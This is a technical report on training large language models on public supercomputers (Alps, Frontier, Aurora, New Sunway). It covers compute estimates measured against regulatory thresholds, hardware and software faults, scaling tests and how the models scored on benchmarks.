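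The process is still partly manual, but Coles and colleagues call it decisive for Apertus. CSCS added nodes when the release deadline was close, and it guaranteed the run a minimum pace when other urgent projects took up most of the machine. The engineers could also change drivers and system settings on the training nodes without affecting other users. The AI cluster had about 1,500 nodes at the time, more than half of the GH200 part of Alps. A smaller cluster of older A100s prepared data and tested the model.

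This flexibility makes AI capacity harder to count. CSCS can reassign nodes to or from AI work with a software change, so the number of suitable chips in the whole machine is a safer figure for an inspector than the number of nodes labelled for AI.

### Checking the compute

The team trained two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens each. The file size supports that count, since the prepared text took up about 63 terabytes, or just under 16 trillion tokens at four bytes each. Each token needs four bytes because the model's vocabulary of 131,072 tokens is too large for a two-byte number.

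Training of the 70-billion-parameter model started on 2,048 chips and moved to 4,096, or 38% of the GH200s in Alps, after 4.4 trillion tokens. It took roughly three months. The smaller model followed, and both were finished by early August 2025, five months after the start. The team originally planned to train on 9 trillion tokens, but could extend the run because of how it set the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step. It kept the rate constant and lowered it only at the end, whereas many developers lower it gradually on a schedule that depends on the planned length of the run. The Apertus team therefore didn't have to fix the length in advance, which is useful on a shared machine, where a project may not know how many chips it will have next month.

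For the larger model, the standard formula gives:

6 × 70 × 10^9 parameters × 15 × 10^12 tokens = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted each type of operation separately and got 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. The short formula leaves out the computation that relates tokens to each other, which accounts for most of the 7% difference. Either figure is more than six times the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty and about a third below the EU's 10^25 threshold. Even the 8-billion-parameter model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice as much as BLOOM.

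The machine's measured speed provides a second check. With 4,096 chips running, each processed 723 tokens per second. At that speed, 15 trillion tokens take 5.8 million GPU-hours, close to the roughly 6 million that the team reports. By the formula, each token requires 4.2 × 10^11 FLOP, so each chip did about 304 trillion useful operations per second, which is 31% of its peak, or 33% by the detailed count. BLOOM's utilisation was 32%, on less than a tenth as many chips.

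However, the 6 million GPU-hours exclude failures, downtime, loading the model and the slow early weeks. Hernández-Cano and colleagues think a repeat with a working set-up would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, although uninterrupted training at the measured speed would take only 59 days. An inspector who knew only that a project had reserved 4,096 chips for 90 days, and who assumed 31% utilisation throughout, would estimate 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over 50% too high and almost at the EU threshold.

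CSCS contributed over 10 million GPU-hours for Apertus and several more specialised models, according to Swisscom (2025), the telecommunications company that is the project's main commercial partner.

### Problems of a shared science machine

During the early runs on 2,048 chips, training speed rose and fell from hour to hour, and jobs often had to restart. The model and its settings had not changed, so the engineers looked for causes in the machine.

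One cause of the uneven training speed was the storage, which all of Alps' users share. During training, thousands of processes keep reading small pieces of text. When another user's job put a heavy load on the same disks, the text arrived late and the GPUs had to wait. CSCS moved the training text and temporary files to flash storage, which handles many small reads well. It kept the checkpoints, the saved copies of the half-finished model, on ordinary hard disks, which handle a few long writes well. The engineers also spread large files over many storage servers, including the 20-gigabyte software package that every node loads at the start of a job. After these changes, the training speed was much steadier.

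The storage trouble returned when the team moved on to the 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model needs far less arithmetic per token, so each chip processed about 7,000 tokens per second, almost ten times as many as with the larger model, and the storage had to keep up. A storage system that is fast enough for a large model may therefore be too slow for a small one, even on fewer nodes.

Apertus also caused problems for other users. Converting the text into tokens took only about 60 node-hours, but it loaded the shared disks so heavily that they were less available to everyone else. The team also had to fetch the current opt-out file from each website so that it could leave out those whose owners had opted out of AI training. CSCS has a very fast connection, and internet providers mistook the flood of requests for an attack. If they had blocked the centre's addresses, scientists with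 no part in the project would have lost access to outside services. CSCS has since changed its procedures and monitoring.

The network also caused delays. Alps uses Slingshot-11, which is made by HPE and common in supercomputers. It sorts messages into traffic classes so that short control messages do not queue behind bulk data. CSCS timed the communication patterns used in AI training and found that they slowed as the number of nodes grew. With help from HPE and Nvidia, the engineers traced the slowdown to libfabric, the software that programs use to reach the network. Libfabric was sending certain read requests in the default traffic class, where they got stuck whenever the network was busy. In training, every chip has to wait for the slowest exchange, so a few late messages can hold up thousands of GPUs. The fix is now in the public version of libfabric.

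Nvidia's communication software also needs an adapter, written by Amazon, to work with this network. Mismatched versions of the adapter and libfabric made communication unstable and restarts slow until CSCS settled on a tested pair.

Long jobs also kept crashing because of a fault in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The fault was a race condition, an error that occurs only when operations happen in a particular order, and calls from the GPU driver could trigger it. Linux developers had published a fix in 2022, but three years later the newest kernel that had passed testing on Alps still lacked it. CSCS built the fix into Nvidia's driver instead of waiting for a new kernel. Any cluster with that kernel could have crashed this way, but a company with a single-purpose cluster can probably update its kernel sooner than a centre that has to test each version for many kinds of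 users.

To reduce delays from queueing, CSCS raised the time limit for large jobs to 48 hours and reserved a group of nodes for them, with spares in case of failure. Each job queued its successor once it had started properly. A few minutes before the time limit, the scheduler sent a warning signal, and the job saved the model and stopped. Training was also interrupted when a storm disrupted the system that cools Alps with lake water, and when other teams needed the machine for their entries to the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for supercomputing.

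### Problems any large cluster would meet

Other faults came from Nvidia's chips and software, or from the sheer number of chips. Linux keeps copies of recently read files in spare memory so it can reopen them faster. On a GH200, the CPU and GPU share one pool of memory, so some of these copies ended up in the GPU's part. Linux should have removed them when the training job needed the space, but a defect often prevented this, and the job ran out of memory. The failures appeared on different nodes each time, which made the cause hard to find.

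CSCS began clearing the file copies before each job and excluding any node with less than 90% of its GPU memory available. This helped at the start of a job, but the copies could build up again later, and only a newer driver solved the problem. The engineers also had to switch off a driver feature that moved frequently used data into GPU memory, because it kept interrupting some of the CPU cores. Companies that rent GH200s could run into the same faults. *SuperOffload* (2025), a paper on training with these chips, says that cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft offer them.

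Many large jobs crashed before training began. When a job starts, an Nvidia library compiles part of the GPU code into machine instructions, and this step sometimes failed. The failures were hard to reproduce in small tests but almost certain at full scale, because one crash anywhere stops the whole job. CSCS first packaged a newer version of the library with the training software and later upgraded the whole package. It measured the same effect of scale in a later fault, in which two programs on a node sometimes picked the same network port. The chance of a collision was about 0.6% at small scale and 78% on 256 nodes, close to the 79% expected if each node independently had a 0.6% chance of failing (1 − 0.994^256).

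The remaining work was ordinary tuning. The team split each layer of the model over the four chips of a single node and combined many small exchanges of gradients into fewer large ones. It also fixed a bug in the training software that had begun to destabilise learning on 4,096 chips. A GH200 has a fixed power budget, and language model training depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed, so CSCS gave its users an option to shift power from the memory to the processor cores.

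At this scale, the engineers expected some part of the machine to fail every few hours. The training software saved the model every 250 steps. Each step processed 16.8 million tokens in just under six seconds, so the software saved a checkpoint about every 24 minutes. A crash lost 12 minutes of work on average, or about 800 GPU-hours on 4,096 chips. BLOOM's developers saved only every three hours, but they lost less per crash, about 580 GPU-hours, because they used only 384 chips.

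The team chose the interval with the Young–Daly formula, which balances the time spent on saving against the work lost in crashes:

best interval ≈ √(2 × time lost per save × average time between failures)

If each save takes ten seconds and a failure occurs every four hours, the formula gives an interval of nine minutes between saves. The longer interval on Alps suggests that saves took more than ten seconds or that failures were rarer.

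Hernández-Cano and colleagues saw no major jumps in error during training and had to return to an earlier checkpoint only once for the larger model, probably because of a hardware fault.

### Speed on 4,096 chips

CSCS also measured how much each chip slowed down as the job spread over more chips. It used a strong-scaling test, which keeps the total work per step the same as the number of chips grows, so each chip does less work between data exchanges. The test began with 32 chips, the fewest with enough memory for the 70-billion-parameter model. On 4,096 chips, 128 times as many, training ran about 102 times as fast, a scaling efficiency of 80%. Each chip processed 723 tokens per second in the largest test, which implies about 900 in the smallest.

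This result comes from 38% of the GH200s in Alps. At the same efficiency, the whole machine could repeat the run in about three weeks, but CSCS has not published a test at that size. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 87 days of uninterrupted training on the same 4,096 chips, by the team's detailed count.

The team tried to speed up training of the smaller model by switching to 8-bit numbers (FP8) after about 8 trillion tokens. Training sped up by 26%, but 300 billion tokens later the model's error rose sharply, so the team went back to the checkpoint from before the switch and continued in BF16. Some of the same researchers later got FP8 training to work more reliably with a modified model design. Estimates of a machine's capacity based on its FP8 peak assume that a team can get FP8 training to work, which the Apertus team could not do in time on Alps in 2025.

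### How Apertus compared with company models

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the chat versions of Apertus against other models that anyone can download. The table shows some of their results, in per cent. MMLU is an exam-style test of general knowledge. GPQA is a set of hard science questions, each with four possible answers, so guessing gives about 25%. The other two columns are averages over several tests.

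| Model | Developer | MMLU | Coding and maths | Cultural knowledge | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Swiss AI Initiative | 69.6 | 54.4 | 61.5 | 30.6 |
| Apertus 8B | Swiss AI Initiative | 60.9 | 44.2 | 58.6 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 87.5 | 74.3 | 69.6 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | 86.6 | 74.6 | 66.8 | 46.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 83.6 | 73.1 | 67.7 | 45.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute for AI | 77.9 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 35.0 |

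Apertus 70B scored well below the company models, including Google's, which is less than half its size. It also trailed OLMo 2, from a non-profit institute, on everything in the table except cultural knowledge. It did better in less common languages. Before chat training, it scored highest of all the tested models on XCOPA, a multilingual test of common sense. The chat version beat Llama 3.3 at translating between German and Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language.

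Before chat training, Apertus 70B scored 65.2% on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 75.9%. The two models are the same size and trained on about the same number of tokens, so a lack of compute does not explain the gap. The Swiss team suspects that it set the learning rate too low for the 70-billion-parameter model. That would help explain why this model was only modestly better than the smaller Apertus model, but the team did not have time to test other values at scale. Another possible cause is that about 40% of the training text, which covered 1,811 languages, was not in English. Leaving out websites that had opted out probably mattered less, because it removed only about 8% of the tokens in the main English collection.

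Coding and maths scores depend heavily on the training a model gets after pretraining. Unlike most of the competing models, the first version of Apertus had not gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in which a model tries many solutions and training reinforces the ones that work.

Some early users called Apertus "unusable", according to *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), an article for the Swiss broadcaster SWI swissinfo.ch. A year after its launch, the model had four million downloads and some practical uses, but it was still weak on important tasks.

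### Reinforcement learning and Apertus 1.5

The team also used Alps to turn the pretrained models into chatbots. It trained them on example conversations and then on sample answers, using a method that learns from a numerical score for each answer. To filter the examples for politically sensitive content, volunteers labelled a sample by hand, and the team used their labels to choose an automatic classifier for the rest. The best candidate was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

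Reinforcement learning was harder to run. A single job has to generate answers with several copies of the model, score them and update the model. Coles and colleagues found that the available software worked for small experiments but broke on hundreds of nodes. The port collisions came from this work, as did a problem with loading the model, because every chip tried to read the 150-gigabyte file from the shared disks at once. CSCS changed the software so that one process reads the file and passes it to the others over the network. Rebuilding the whole software package could take ten hours, so each attempted fix was slow to test. Eventually, jobs ran for 18 to 24 hours without interruption.

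In July 2026, ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS released Apertus 1.5, an update of the same two models that can also process images and, experimentally, speech. *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), by Public AI, which offers Apertus to users abroad, reports that the larger model was trained on 2 trillion more tokens and the smaller on 4 trillion more. The larger model's extra training took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 13% of the original run and more than twice the compute used to train BLOOM. Its total training compute is still below 10^25 FLOP.

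Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in the announcement from CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Public AI expected Apertus 2 within "months, not years", but in autumn 2026 version 1.5 was still the current release on the project's website, Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*.

### What other centres can learn from one case

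Apertus shows that a public centre can keep about 4,000 chips working on one language model for months, at a utilisation similar to BLOOM's, while other scientists use the rest of the machine. How easily another centre could do the same depends partly on its hardware. *SuperOffload* lists GH200 machines in Germany (JUPITER), Poland (Helios), Japan (Miyabi), France (EXA1-HE) and Britain (Isambard-AI). These centres can use the driver and memory fixes directly. Frontier, Aurora and LUMI have the same kind of network as Alps, so the libfabric repair is relevant to them, but their chips come from AMD or Intel and have their own software faults. Because Apertus is a dense model, it gives no direct evidence of how well Alps would train a large mixture-of-experts model, a question CSCS was still studying in 2026.

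Staff may be harder to find than chips. Hernández-Cano and colleagues credit 16 people with the infrastructure work, 15 of them at CSCS, and engineers from HPE and Nvidia co-wrote the later paper. The core of the project took eight months, after preparations that began in 2024, and CSCS had been running an early version of its AI service since 2023. A centre that started now could probably move faster because it would have the published fixes and training code.

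Apertus was the flagship of a national programme, and CSCS rearranged a shared machine to meet its deadline. A research group with an ordinary grant could not expect the same priority. Centres have little reason to publish detailed accounts of large runs that failed, so Apertus's success is weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

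## Speed tests in the United States: Frontier and Aurora

In December 2023, Dash and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory published speed tests of language models on Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer in the world. The models had 22 billion, 175 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and the largest ran for ten training steps. Several news outlets wrongly reported that Frontier had trained a trillion-parameter model. Dash and colleagues write that they never aimed to train the models to completion, and Lockwood makes the same point twice because so many articles had got it wrong.

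According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Going big*, the training ran for a few hours on about 100 million tokens of test data. Even training the largest model on all those tokens would have taken only 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/600 of the compute used to train BLOOM. Feiyi Wang, one of the study's leaders, said the training came nowhere near completion.

Frontier has 9,408 nodes, each with four AMD MI250X cards. As on LUMI, software treats the two chips on a card as separate GPUs, each with 64 gigabytes of memory, so Frontier's 37,632 cards count as 75,264 GPUs. Each chip has a 16-bit peak of 191.5 trillion operations per second, about a fifth of an H100's.

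### Moving the software from Nvidia to AMD

The Oak Ridge team worked with Megatron-DeepSpeed, the package used to train BLOOM. Parts of it are written in CUDA, which runs only on Nvidia chips. The team used an automatic tool to translate that code into HIP, AMD's close equivalent, and recompiled it. DeepSpeed normally compiles some of its components while a job is running. This failed with AMD's software, so the team built all of them in advance. It also rewrote the start-up procedure, in which every process needs the network address of one lead node, to work with Frontier's job scheduler.

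AMD's developers helped supply a version of APEX, an Nvidia library for training with a mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. The team also adapted FlashAttention, a faster way to compute how the tokens in a passage relate to each other, which increased speed by up to 30%. As on Alps, an adapter written by Amazon connected the communication software to the Slingshot network and made it more stable.

Lockwood considers the port the most valuable part of the study. Engineers at AI companies already knew most of the study's advice on how to split a model, and a model with 30 trillion parameters had been tested similarly in 2021 on just 512 GPUs. But all earlier demonstrations of this kind had used Nvidia chips, which Frontier doesn't have. The team got good speeds from Frontier mostly with existing software.

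### The search for the best split

Dash and colleagues first varied one setting at a time to find the best way to split a model over Frontier's chips. A small model ran more slowly when they split each layer across more chips within a node. Adding pipeline stages also slowed training, unless they divided each batch into proportionally more pieces.

The team then used an automated search tool, DeepHyper, to tune the training settings for the 175-billion-parameter model. The search ran on 128 nodes, and each trial used up to 16 of them for at most 20 minutes. Many trials ran out of memory, but these failures became rarer as the tool learned which settings to avoid. Micro-batch size, the number of passages a chip processes at once, affected speed the most, followed by tensor parallelism and then pipeline parallelism.

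The search alone did not find the team's final settings. Its best trial reached a speed of 22, presumably in trillions of operations per second per half-card, while the final settings reached 69. The search tried micro-batches of 4 to 20 passages, and the final settings use one.

For the trillion-parameter model, the team split each layer across the eight half-cards of a node and divided the 128 layers into 64 pipeline stages. One copy of the model therefore filled 512 half-cards, or 64 nodes. The largest test ran six copies side by side on 3,072 half-cards.

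### Speed and scaling

| Model | Speed per half-card (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of peak | Largest scaling test (half-cards) | Strong-scaling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 billion | 73.5 | 38.4% | – | – |
| 175 billion | 69.2 | 36.1% | 1,024 | 89.9% |
| 1 trillion | 61.2 | 32.0% | 3,072 | 87.1% |

The shares of peak may somewhat overstate utilisation. As with BLOOM, the chips recalculated intermediate results, and the published speeds count hardware FLOP, which include this extra work. Dash and colleagues say that hardware and model FLOP agreed closely. But with full recalculation, the hardware count should be about a third higher than the model count, and the useful share for the trillion-parameter model would be 24%.

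The strong-scaling tests used a fixed batch of about 8,000 passages. The team also ran a weak-scaling test, in which the batch grew in proportion to the number of copies of the model. Efficiency in that test was 100% from 1,024 to 3,072 half-cards.

Weak scaling is easier, but the result does not extend to the whole machine. When batches get too large, the model learns less from each additional passage, and training can become unstable. The largest batch that Dash and colleagues knew of in an open model's training was 16 million tokens, or about 8,000 passages of 2,048 tokens. Their weak-scaling test reached 9,600 passages. Filling Frontier by weak scaling would take 147 copies of the model and about 480 million tokens per step, 30 times the largest batch they knew of. They consider this limit on batch size a major obstacle to using a large part of the machine for one model.

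### How 4% of the machine became 8%

Tom's Hardware's *Frontier trained a ChatGPT-sized large language model* reported that the researchers needed only 3,072 of Frontier's 37,888 GPUs, or 8%. The article's total counts whole cards, but the 3,072 GPUs are half-cards, as a footnote in the paper explains. The test therefore used 1,536 cards in 384 nodes, about 4% of Frontier.

The mistake made Frontier look half as powerful as it is, since the test needed half the share of the machine that the headline gave. The word "trained" was a far bigger error in the other direction, because it suggested that a small part of Frontier could produce a trillion-parameter model in a reasonable time. A reader asked in the comments how long the training had taken, which the article did not mention.

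The paper's opening example allows an estimate. It describes a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 parameters × 20 × 10^12 tokens = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The example's total compute is 12 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and slightly above California's threshold for a frontier model. In the test, 3,072 half-cards each ran at 61.2 trillion operations per second, for a total of 1.88 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At that speed, the example would take 6.4 × 10^8 seconds, or about 20 years. If the measured speed includes full recalculation, it would take about 27 years.

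Lockwood estimated that training on 1 to 30 trillion tokens would take 107 days to 9.8 years on the same 3,072 half-cards, assuming that the chips ran at their peak speed. At the measured speed, it would take about one to 30 years. The one-year run would train the model on one token per parameter, half as many as BLOOM had.

### Larger tests on Frontier

A team led from the University of Maryland later used much more of Frontier, testing a 320-billion-parameter model on 32,768 half-cards, or 44% of the machine (Singh, Singhania and colleagues, 2025, *Democratizing AI*). Their software, AxoNN, splits the large multiplications inside each layer along three dimensions and adds data parallelism as a fourth. The work can be divided among thousands of half-cards in many ways, so AxoNN predicts the communication time for each and the team tests only the most promising.

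AxoNN also times different ways of doing each multiplication during the first step. A multiplication can read its tables of numbers by row or by column, and AMD's library reached only 6% of peak on one of these variants, compared with 55% on others. Avoiding that variant cut the time spent on arithmetic for the 320-billion-parameter model from 30 seconds to 13.

| Half-cards | Share of Frontier | Parameters | Total speed (10^15 FLOP/s) | Share of peak |
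|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.7% | 5 billion | 40 | 41.1% |
| 4,096 | 5% | 40 billion | 296 | 37.6% |
| 8,192 | 11% | 80 billion | 571 | 36.3% |
| 16,384 | 22% | 160 billion | 1,020 | 32.4% |
| 32,768 | 44% | 320 billion | 1,381 | 22.0% |

Training scaled efficiently up to about a tenth of the machine. But the last doubling, from 16,384 to 32,768 half-cards, raised total speed by only 35%, because the chips spent more of their time exchanging data. Scaling efficiency in this largest test was 53.5% relative to the smallest.

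Part of Frontier's low utilisation comes from the chip itself. In a test by Singh and colleagues that only multiplied large matrices, half of one AMD card reached 125 trillion operations per second, 65% of its advertised peak. An Nvidia A100 reached 90% of its peak in the same test. Applying one utilisation figure to both chips' advertised peaks will therefore overstate the AMD chip's capacity relative to the A100's.

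Each measurement covered ten steps, and the team averaged the last eight. At the speed in the table, ten steps of the largest model take about five minutes. From similar short tests on 8,192 half-cards, the team projected that training on 2 trillion tokens would take 25.5 days for an 80-billion-parameter model and 15 months for a 640-billion-parameter model.

The standard formula gives 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the smaller of these models. Finishing in 25.5 days would require a utilisation of about 28%, noticeably below the 36% in the table. Recalculation probably explains most of the difference, because it was switched on in these tests too. The paper reports a strong-scaling efficiency above 90% for both models. For the larger one, however, going from 512 to 8,192 half-cards cut the projected time from 14 years to 15 months. That is an 11-fold speedup from 16 times as many half-cards, an efficiency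 of about 70%.

Singh and colleagues ran AxoNN on two other public machines. It reached 48.5% of peak on 4,096 A100s of Perlmutter, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and 27% on 4,096 chips of Alps. Apertus later sustained 31% on the same number of Alps chips for months. With better software or a more suitable model, a machine can therefore run faster than it did in a speed test.

### Working around Frontier's network

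Frontier's links get slower with distance. The two halves of a card exchange data at up to 200 gigabytes per second, but a whole node has only about 100 gigabytes per second to the rest of the machine, half what a common type of Nvidia A100 node has. This slows sharded data parallelism badly, because the chips keep fetching slices of the model from other chips across the whole job.

In *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning*, Xu, Shafi and colleagues (2025) split the model's data to suit the speed of the links between chips. They split the parameters over the two halves of one card, the gradients over the eight half-cards of one node, and the optimiser's data over the whole job. They also compressed most of the data sent between chips to 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. On 384 half-cards, a 20-billion-parameter model trained 1.7 times as fast as with the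 best existing version of the method and 2.4 times as fast as with the basic version. Scaling efficiency was 94%.

The drawback is memory use. Each half-card stores 1.5 bytes per parameter for the model and a quarter of a byte for gradients. At 36 billion parameters this takes up 63 of its 64 gigabytes, which is why the team gives about 36 billion as the limit. The team had also compared learning curves with and without compression for up to 14 billion tokens and found them similar. This is better evidence than a ten-step test, but 14 billion tokens is a small fraction of a normal training run, and compression errors could show up later.

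Mixture-of-experts models strain the network more, because the router often sends tokens to experts on other nodes. Yuan, Dash and colleagues (2025) found in *X-MoE* that much of this traffic was unnecessary in existing software. When a token needed several experts on the same node, the software sent a separate copy for each, so up to three quarters of the tokens sent were duplicates. It also padded each expert's batch of tokens with zeros to a fixed length, which used up memory.

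After fixing both problems, the team fitted a model with 545 billion parameters, 28.7 billion of them active, on 1,024 half-cards, where the existing packages had all run out of memory. But training reached only 10.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s in total, about 10 trillion per half-card, or 5% of peak. At that speed, training on 1 trillion tokens would take more than six months. Beyond 256 half-cards, the exchanges between experts took over ten times as long as the average. Yuan and colleagues suspect that longer routes between racks and congestion from other users' jobs caused the slowdown.

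This result matters for estimates of public capacity because several of the leading open models are mixtures of experts. A machine that trains dense models at 30% of its peak may be far slower with these, at least until the software improves. Researchers are trying to close this gap on Frontier. *Piper* (2026) estimates memory needs and speed before a job starts, and puts the minimum for a 615-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model at 64 nodes. It finds the highest speed the full model could reach by measuring single layers on one node, which leaves out the traffic between nodes that slowed Yuan and colleagues' runs.

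AMD's next generation of chips has also had a first test on an American public machine. Three nuclear weapons laboratories (Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos) continued training Meta's Llama 3 models on recent scientific papers, each using its own third of the text. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) reports that training of the 8-billion-parameter model sped up almost in proportion to the number of nodes, up to 32. The AMD chips, the same type used in Livermore's El Capitan, matched or slightly beat H100s at the larger node counts. A test on 32 nodes is too small to predict how El Capitan would handle a large run.

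### From ten steps to a finished model

A successful speed test proves that the model fits in memory and that the software runs on the machine. It also measures the speed per chip, which is usually the hardest part of a capacity estimate to guess. But the model need not learn anything during the test, because chips process tokens just as fast when the text is worthless or the model has stopped improving.

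*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model called Huginn on 4,096 of Frontier's half-cards, about 5% of the machine. The first attempt stalled because the model's internal representations became the same for every token. The second recovered from a similar problem within 150 steps and seemed to be training well, but the team then found that the model had learned to ignore its most important component. Neither fault had appeared in small trials, and a ten-step speed test would have missed both. The third attempt, with a changed design and a learning rate a tenth as high, worked.

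Huginn passes each token through the same middle layers an average of 32 times before it makes a prediction, so the usual formula underestimates its training compute. For 3.5 billion parameters and 795 billion training tokens, the formula gives 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Geiping and colleagues say the compute was close to that of an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model, which comes to about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This estimate is about nine times as high and puts the run above the EU's lowest threshold.

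Huginn trained at 109 trillion operations per second per half-card on a single node. On all 512 nodes, the speed fell to between 52 and 64 trillion, and reaching that required custom communication code to avoid a fault in AMD's interconnect. The team trained the model in 21 jobs of up to 12 hours each, mostly in early December 2024. It kept the learning rate constant, as the Apertus team did, and added jobs whenever the machine had room. It never had time to lower the rate at the end, which usually improves a model.

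Frontier has completed at least one run of more than 10^23 FLOP, in at most ten and a half days of machine time. Geiping and colleagues thought it might be the largest completed language model run on AMD chips at the time, by number of devices. The run was too short to show whether the same nodes could keep training for months. Time lost to node failures, saving the model and waiting between jobs adds up over a longer run. *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (2026) calculates such losses from Frontier's usage data. They depend on a job's size and length, how often it fails and how fast it can write to storage.

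A speed test also does not need training text. Lockwood puts the prepared training data for a trillion-parameter model at 60 to 800 terabytes. Dash and colleagues did not have to collect, clean or store nearly that much, and they do not discuss storage in their study.

### The Mula models on Aurora

In April 2026, an Intel team published results from Aurora that include finished models and short tests. Aurora has 10,624 nodes with six Intel GPUs each. Each GPU has two tiles, for a total of 127,488, and software treats each tile as a separate GPU. *AERIS* (2025), a paper about an AI weather model trained on Aurora, gives a peak 16-bit speed of 458 trillion operations per second per GPU, or 229 trillion per tile.

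Vooturi and colleagues wrote their own training library, Optimus, and used it to train a family of models called Mula. The Mula models are separate from AuroraGPT, Argonne's language model project for Aurora.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mula-1B | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| Mula-7B-A1B | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 |
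| Mula-20B-A2B | 20 billion | 2.4 billion | 100 billion | 1.4 × 10^21 |
| Mula-100B-A7B | 100 billion | 7.6 billion | 100 billion | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| Mula-220B-A10B | 220 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 6.0 × 10^21 |

The two smallest models were trained to completion on the whole dataset, each using 3,072 tiles, or 2.4% of Aurora. The mixture-of-experts model matched the dense model's final average score after about 500 billion tokens, an eighth of its training. It finished at 47.3% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, while the dense model never scored better than random guessing.

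The team also had an unusually good way to check that its software was training the model correctly. The Allen Institute for AI had already trained a model of the same design on the same dataset, going through it 1.3 times, and had released versions saved during training. Mula-7B-A1B stayed close to that model throughout and finished with an average of 67.0%, compared with 68.5% for the Allen Institute's model. This showed that Intel's chips and code produce a model about as good as one trained elsewhere, which a speed test can't show.

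Vooturi and colleagues stopped training the three larger models after 2.5% of the dataset. They say they wanted to test different ways of splitting a model. All three learned as expected up to that point, with lower errors for the larger models, but none is a finished model. A headline about a 220-billion-parameter model trained on Aurora would repeat the mistake made with Frontier, although this model was trained on about a thousand times as much text as those in the Frontier tests.

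Optimus sends every token to all the tiles that share a set of experts, whereas the Frontier software sends each token only to the tiles that need it. This moves more data but was faster, because Intel's communication library performs much better with regular patterns. This change, faster code for the experts and a better way to divide the optimiser's data together made the largest model train 1.5 times as fast.

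Optimus also alternates between two saved copies of the partly trained model, so a crash during saving cannot destroy the only copy. It reserves spare nodes and restarts the job automatically when a node fails. Some faulty nodes keep running but produce invalid numbers that would spread through the whole model, so Optimus checks each tile's results and replaces the node if any are invalid. As on Alps, one process loads the model at the start of a job and passes it to the others.

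For the scaling test, the team ran the 220-billion-parameter model on 384 to 12,288 tiles. Each copy of the model used 96 tiles, so the largest test had 128 copies. Efficiency dropped to about 90% above a thousand tiles and then stayed there. To find out whether uneven work among the experts caused the drop, the team repeated the test with a router that gave every expert the same number of tokens, and got similar results.

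The 90% is a ratio between two speeds, but Vooturi and colleagues report neither tokens per second nor utilisation, so readers cannot work out from the test how long Aurora would take to finish training the model. The test also used weak scaling, in which the batch grew with the number of tiles.

The largest test used only 9.6% of Aurora, so its good result is weak evidence of how well training would scale to the whole machine. AxoNN had a similar efficiency of 88% on 11% of Frontier, but its efficiency fell to 53.5% on four times as many chips. Aurora's network may do better or worse than Frontier's.

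## Speed tests in China: BaGuaLu on Sunway and later machines

In 2022, a Chinese team used its BaGuaLu training software to test a model on nearly all of New Sunway, a supercomputer with about 100,000 nodes. The largest language model test on Frontier used 44% of the machine, and the largest on Aurora used less than 10%. Some of the press reported the BaGuaLu test as a finished "brain-scale" model. BaGuaLu-2 followed in 2026, with a test on 12,288 accelerators in a cluster that the paper does not name.

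### BaGuaLu on New Sunway

New Sunway, also called Sunway OceanLight, has no GPUs. Guo and colleagues, who ran part of their flame simulation work there, report that it has 102,400 nodes, each with one Chinese SW26010-Pro processor. Each processor has a peak of 13.8 trillion operations per second in FP64 and 55.3 trillion in FP16. An H100's 16-bit peak is about 18 times as high. Together, the nodes have a 16-bit peak of 5.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, equal to that of about 5,700 H100s.

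*BAGUALU* (Ma, He, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) came from Tsinghua University and several partners. The team used 96,000 nodes, 94% of Guo and colleagues' total. Each processor has 390 cores, which gives the "over 37 million cores" of the paper's title. On this hardware, a mixture-of-experts model with 14.5 trillion parameters trained at 1.002 exaflops per second:

peak of the nodes used = 96,000 × 55.3 × 10^12 = 5.31 × 10^18 FLOP/s

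share of peak = 1.002 × 10^18 / 5.31 × 10^18 ≈ 19%

BLOOM and Apertus both trained at over 30% of peak, but they were dense models on far fewer chips. Yuan and colleagues' mixture-of-experts test on Frontier reached only 5%, on 1,024 half-cards.

BaGuaLu spread the experts, which hold almost all of the model's parameters, across the nodes and sent each token to the nodes holding the experts chosen for it. It used data parallelism for the much smaller layers that every token passes through. A sharded optimiser saved memory by giving each node only a slice of the optimiser's data to store and update.

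New Sunway's network slows the traffic between experts. Guo and colleagues describe groups of 256 nodes that share 48 links to the rest of the machine. If every node in a group sends data outside the group at once, each gets about a fifth of its normal speed. This probably accounts for some of the lost performance.

Training also slows down when the router sends too many tokens to one expert, because all the other nodes have to wait for that expert's node to finish. BaGuaLu evens out the number of tokens each expert receives, but this kind of balancing can send a token to a less suitable expert.

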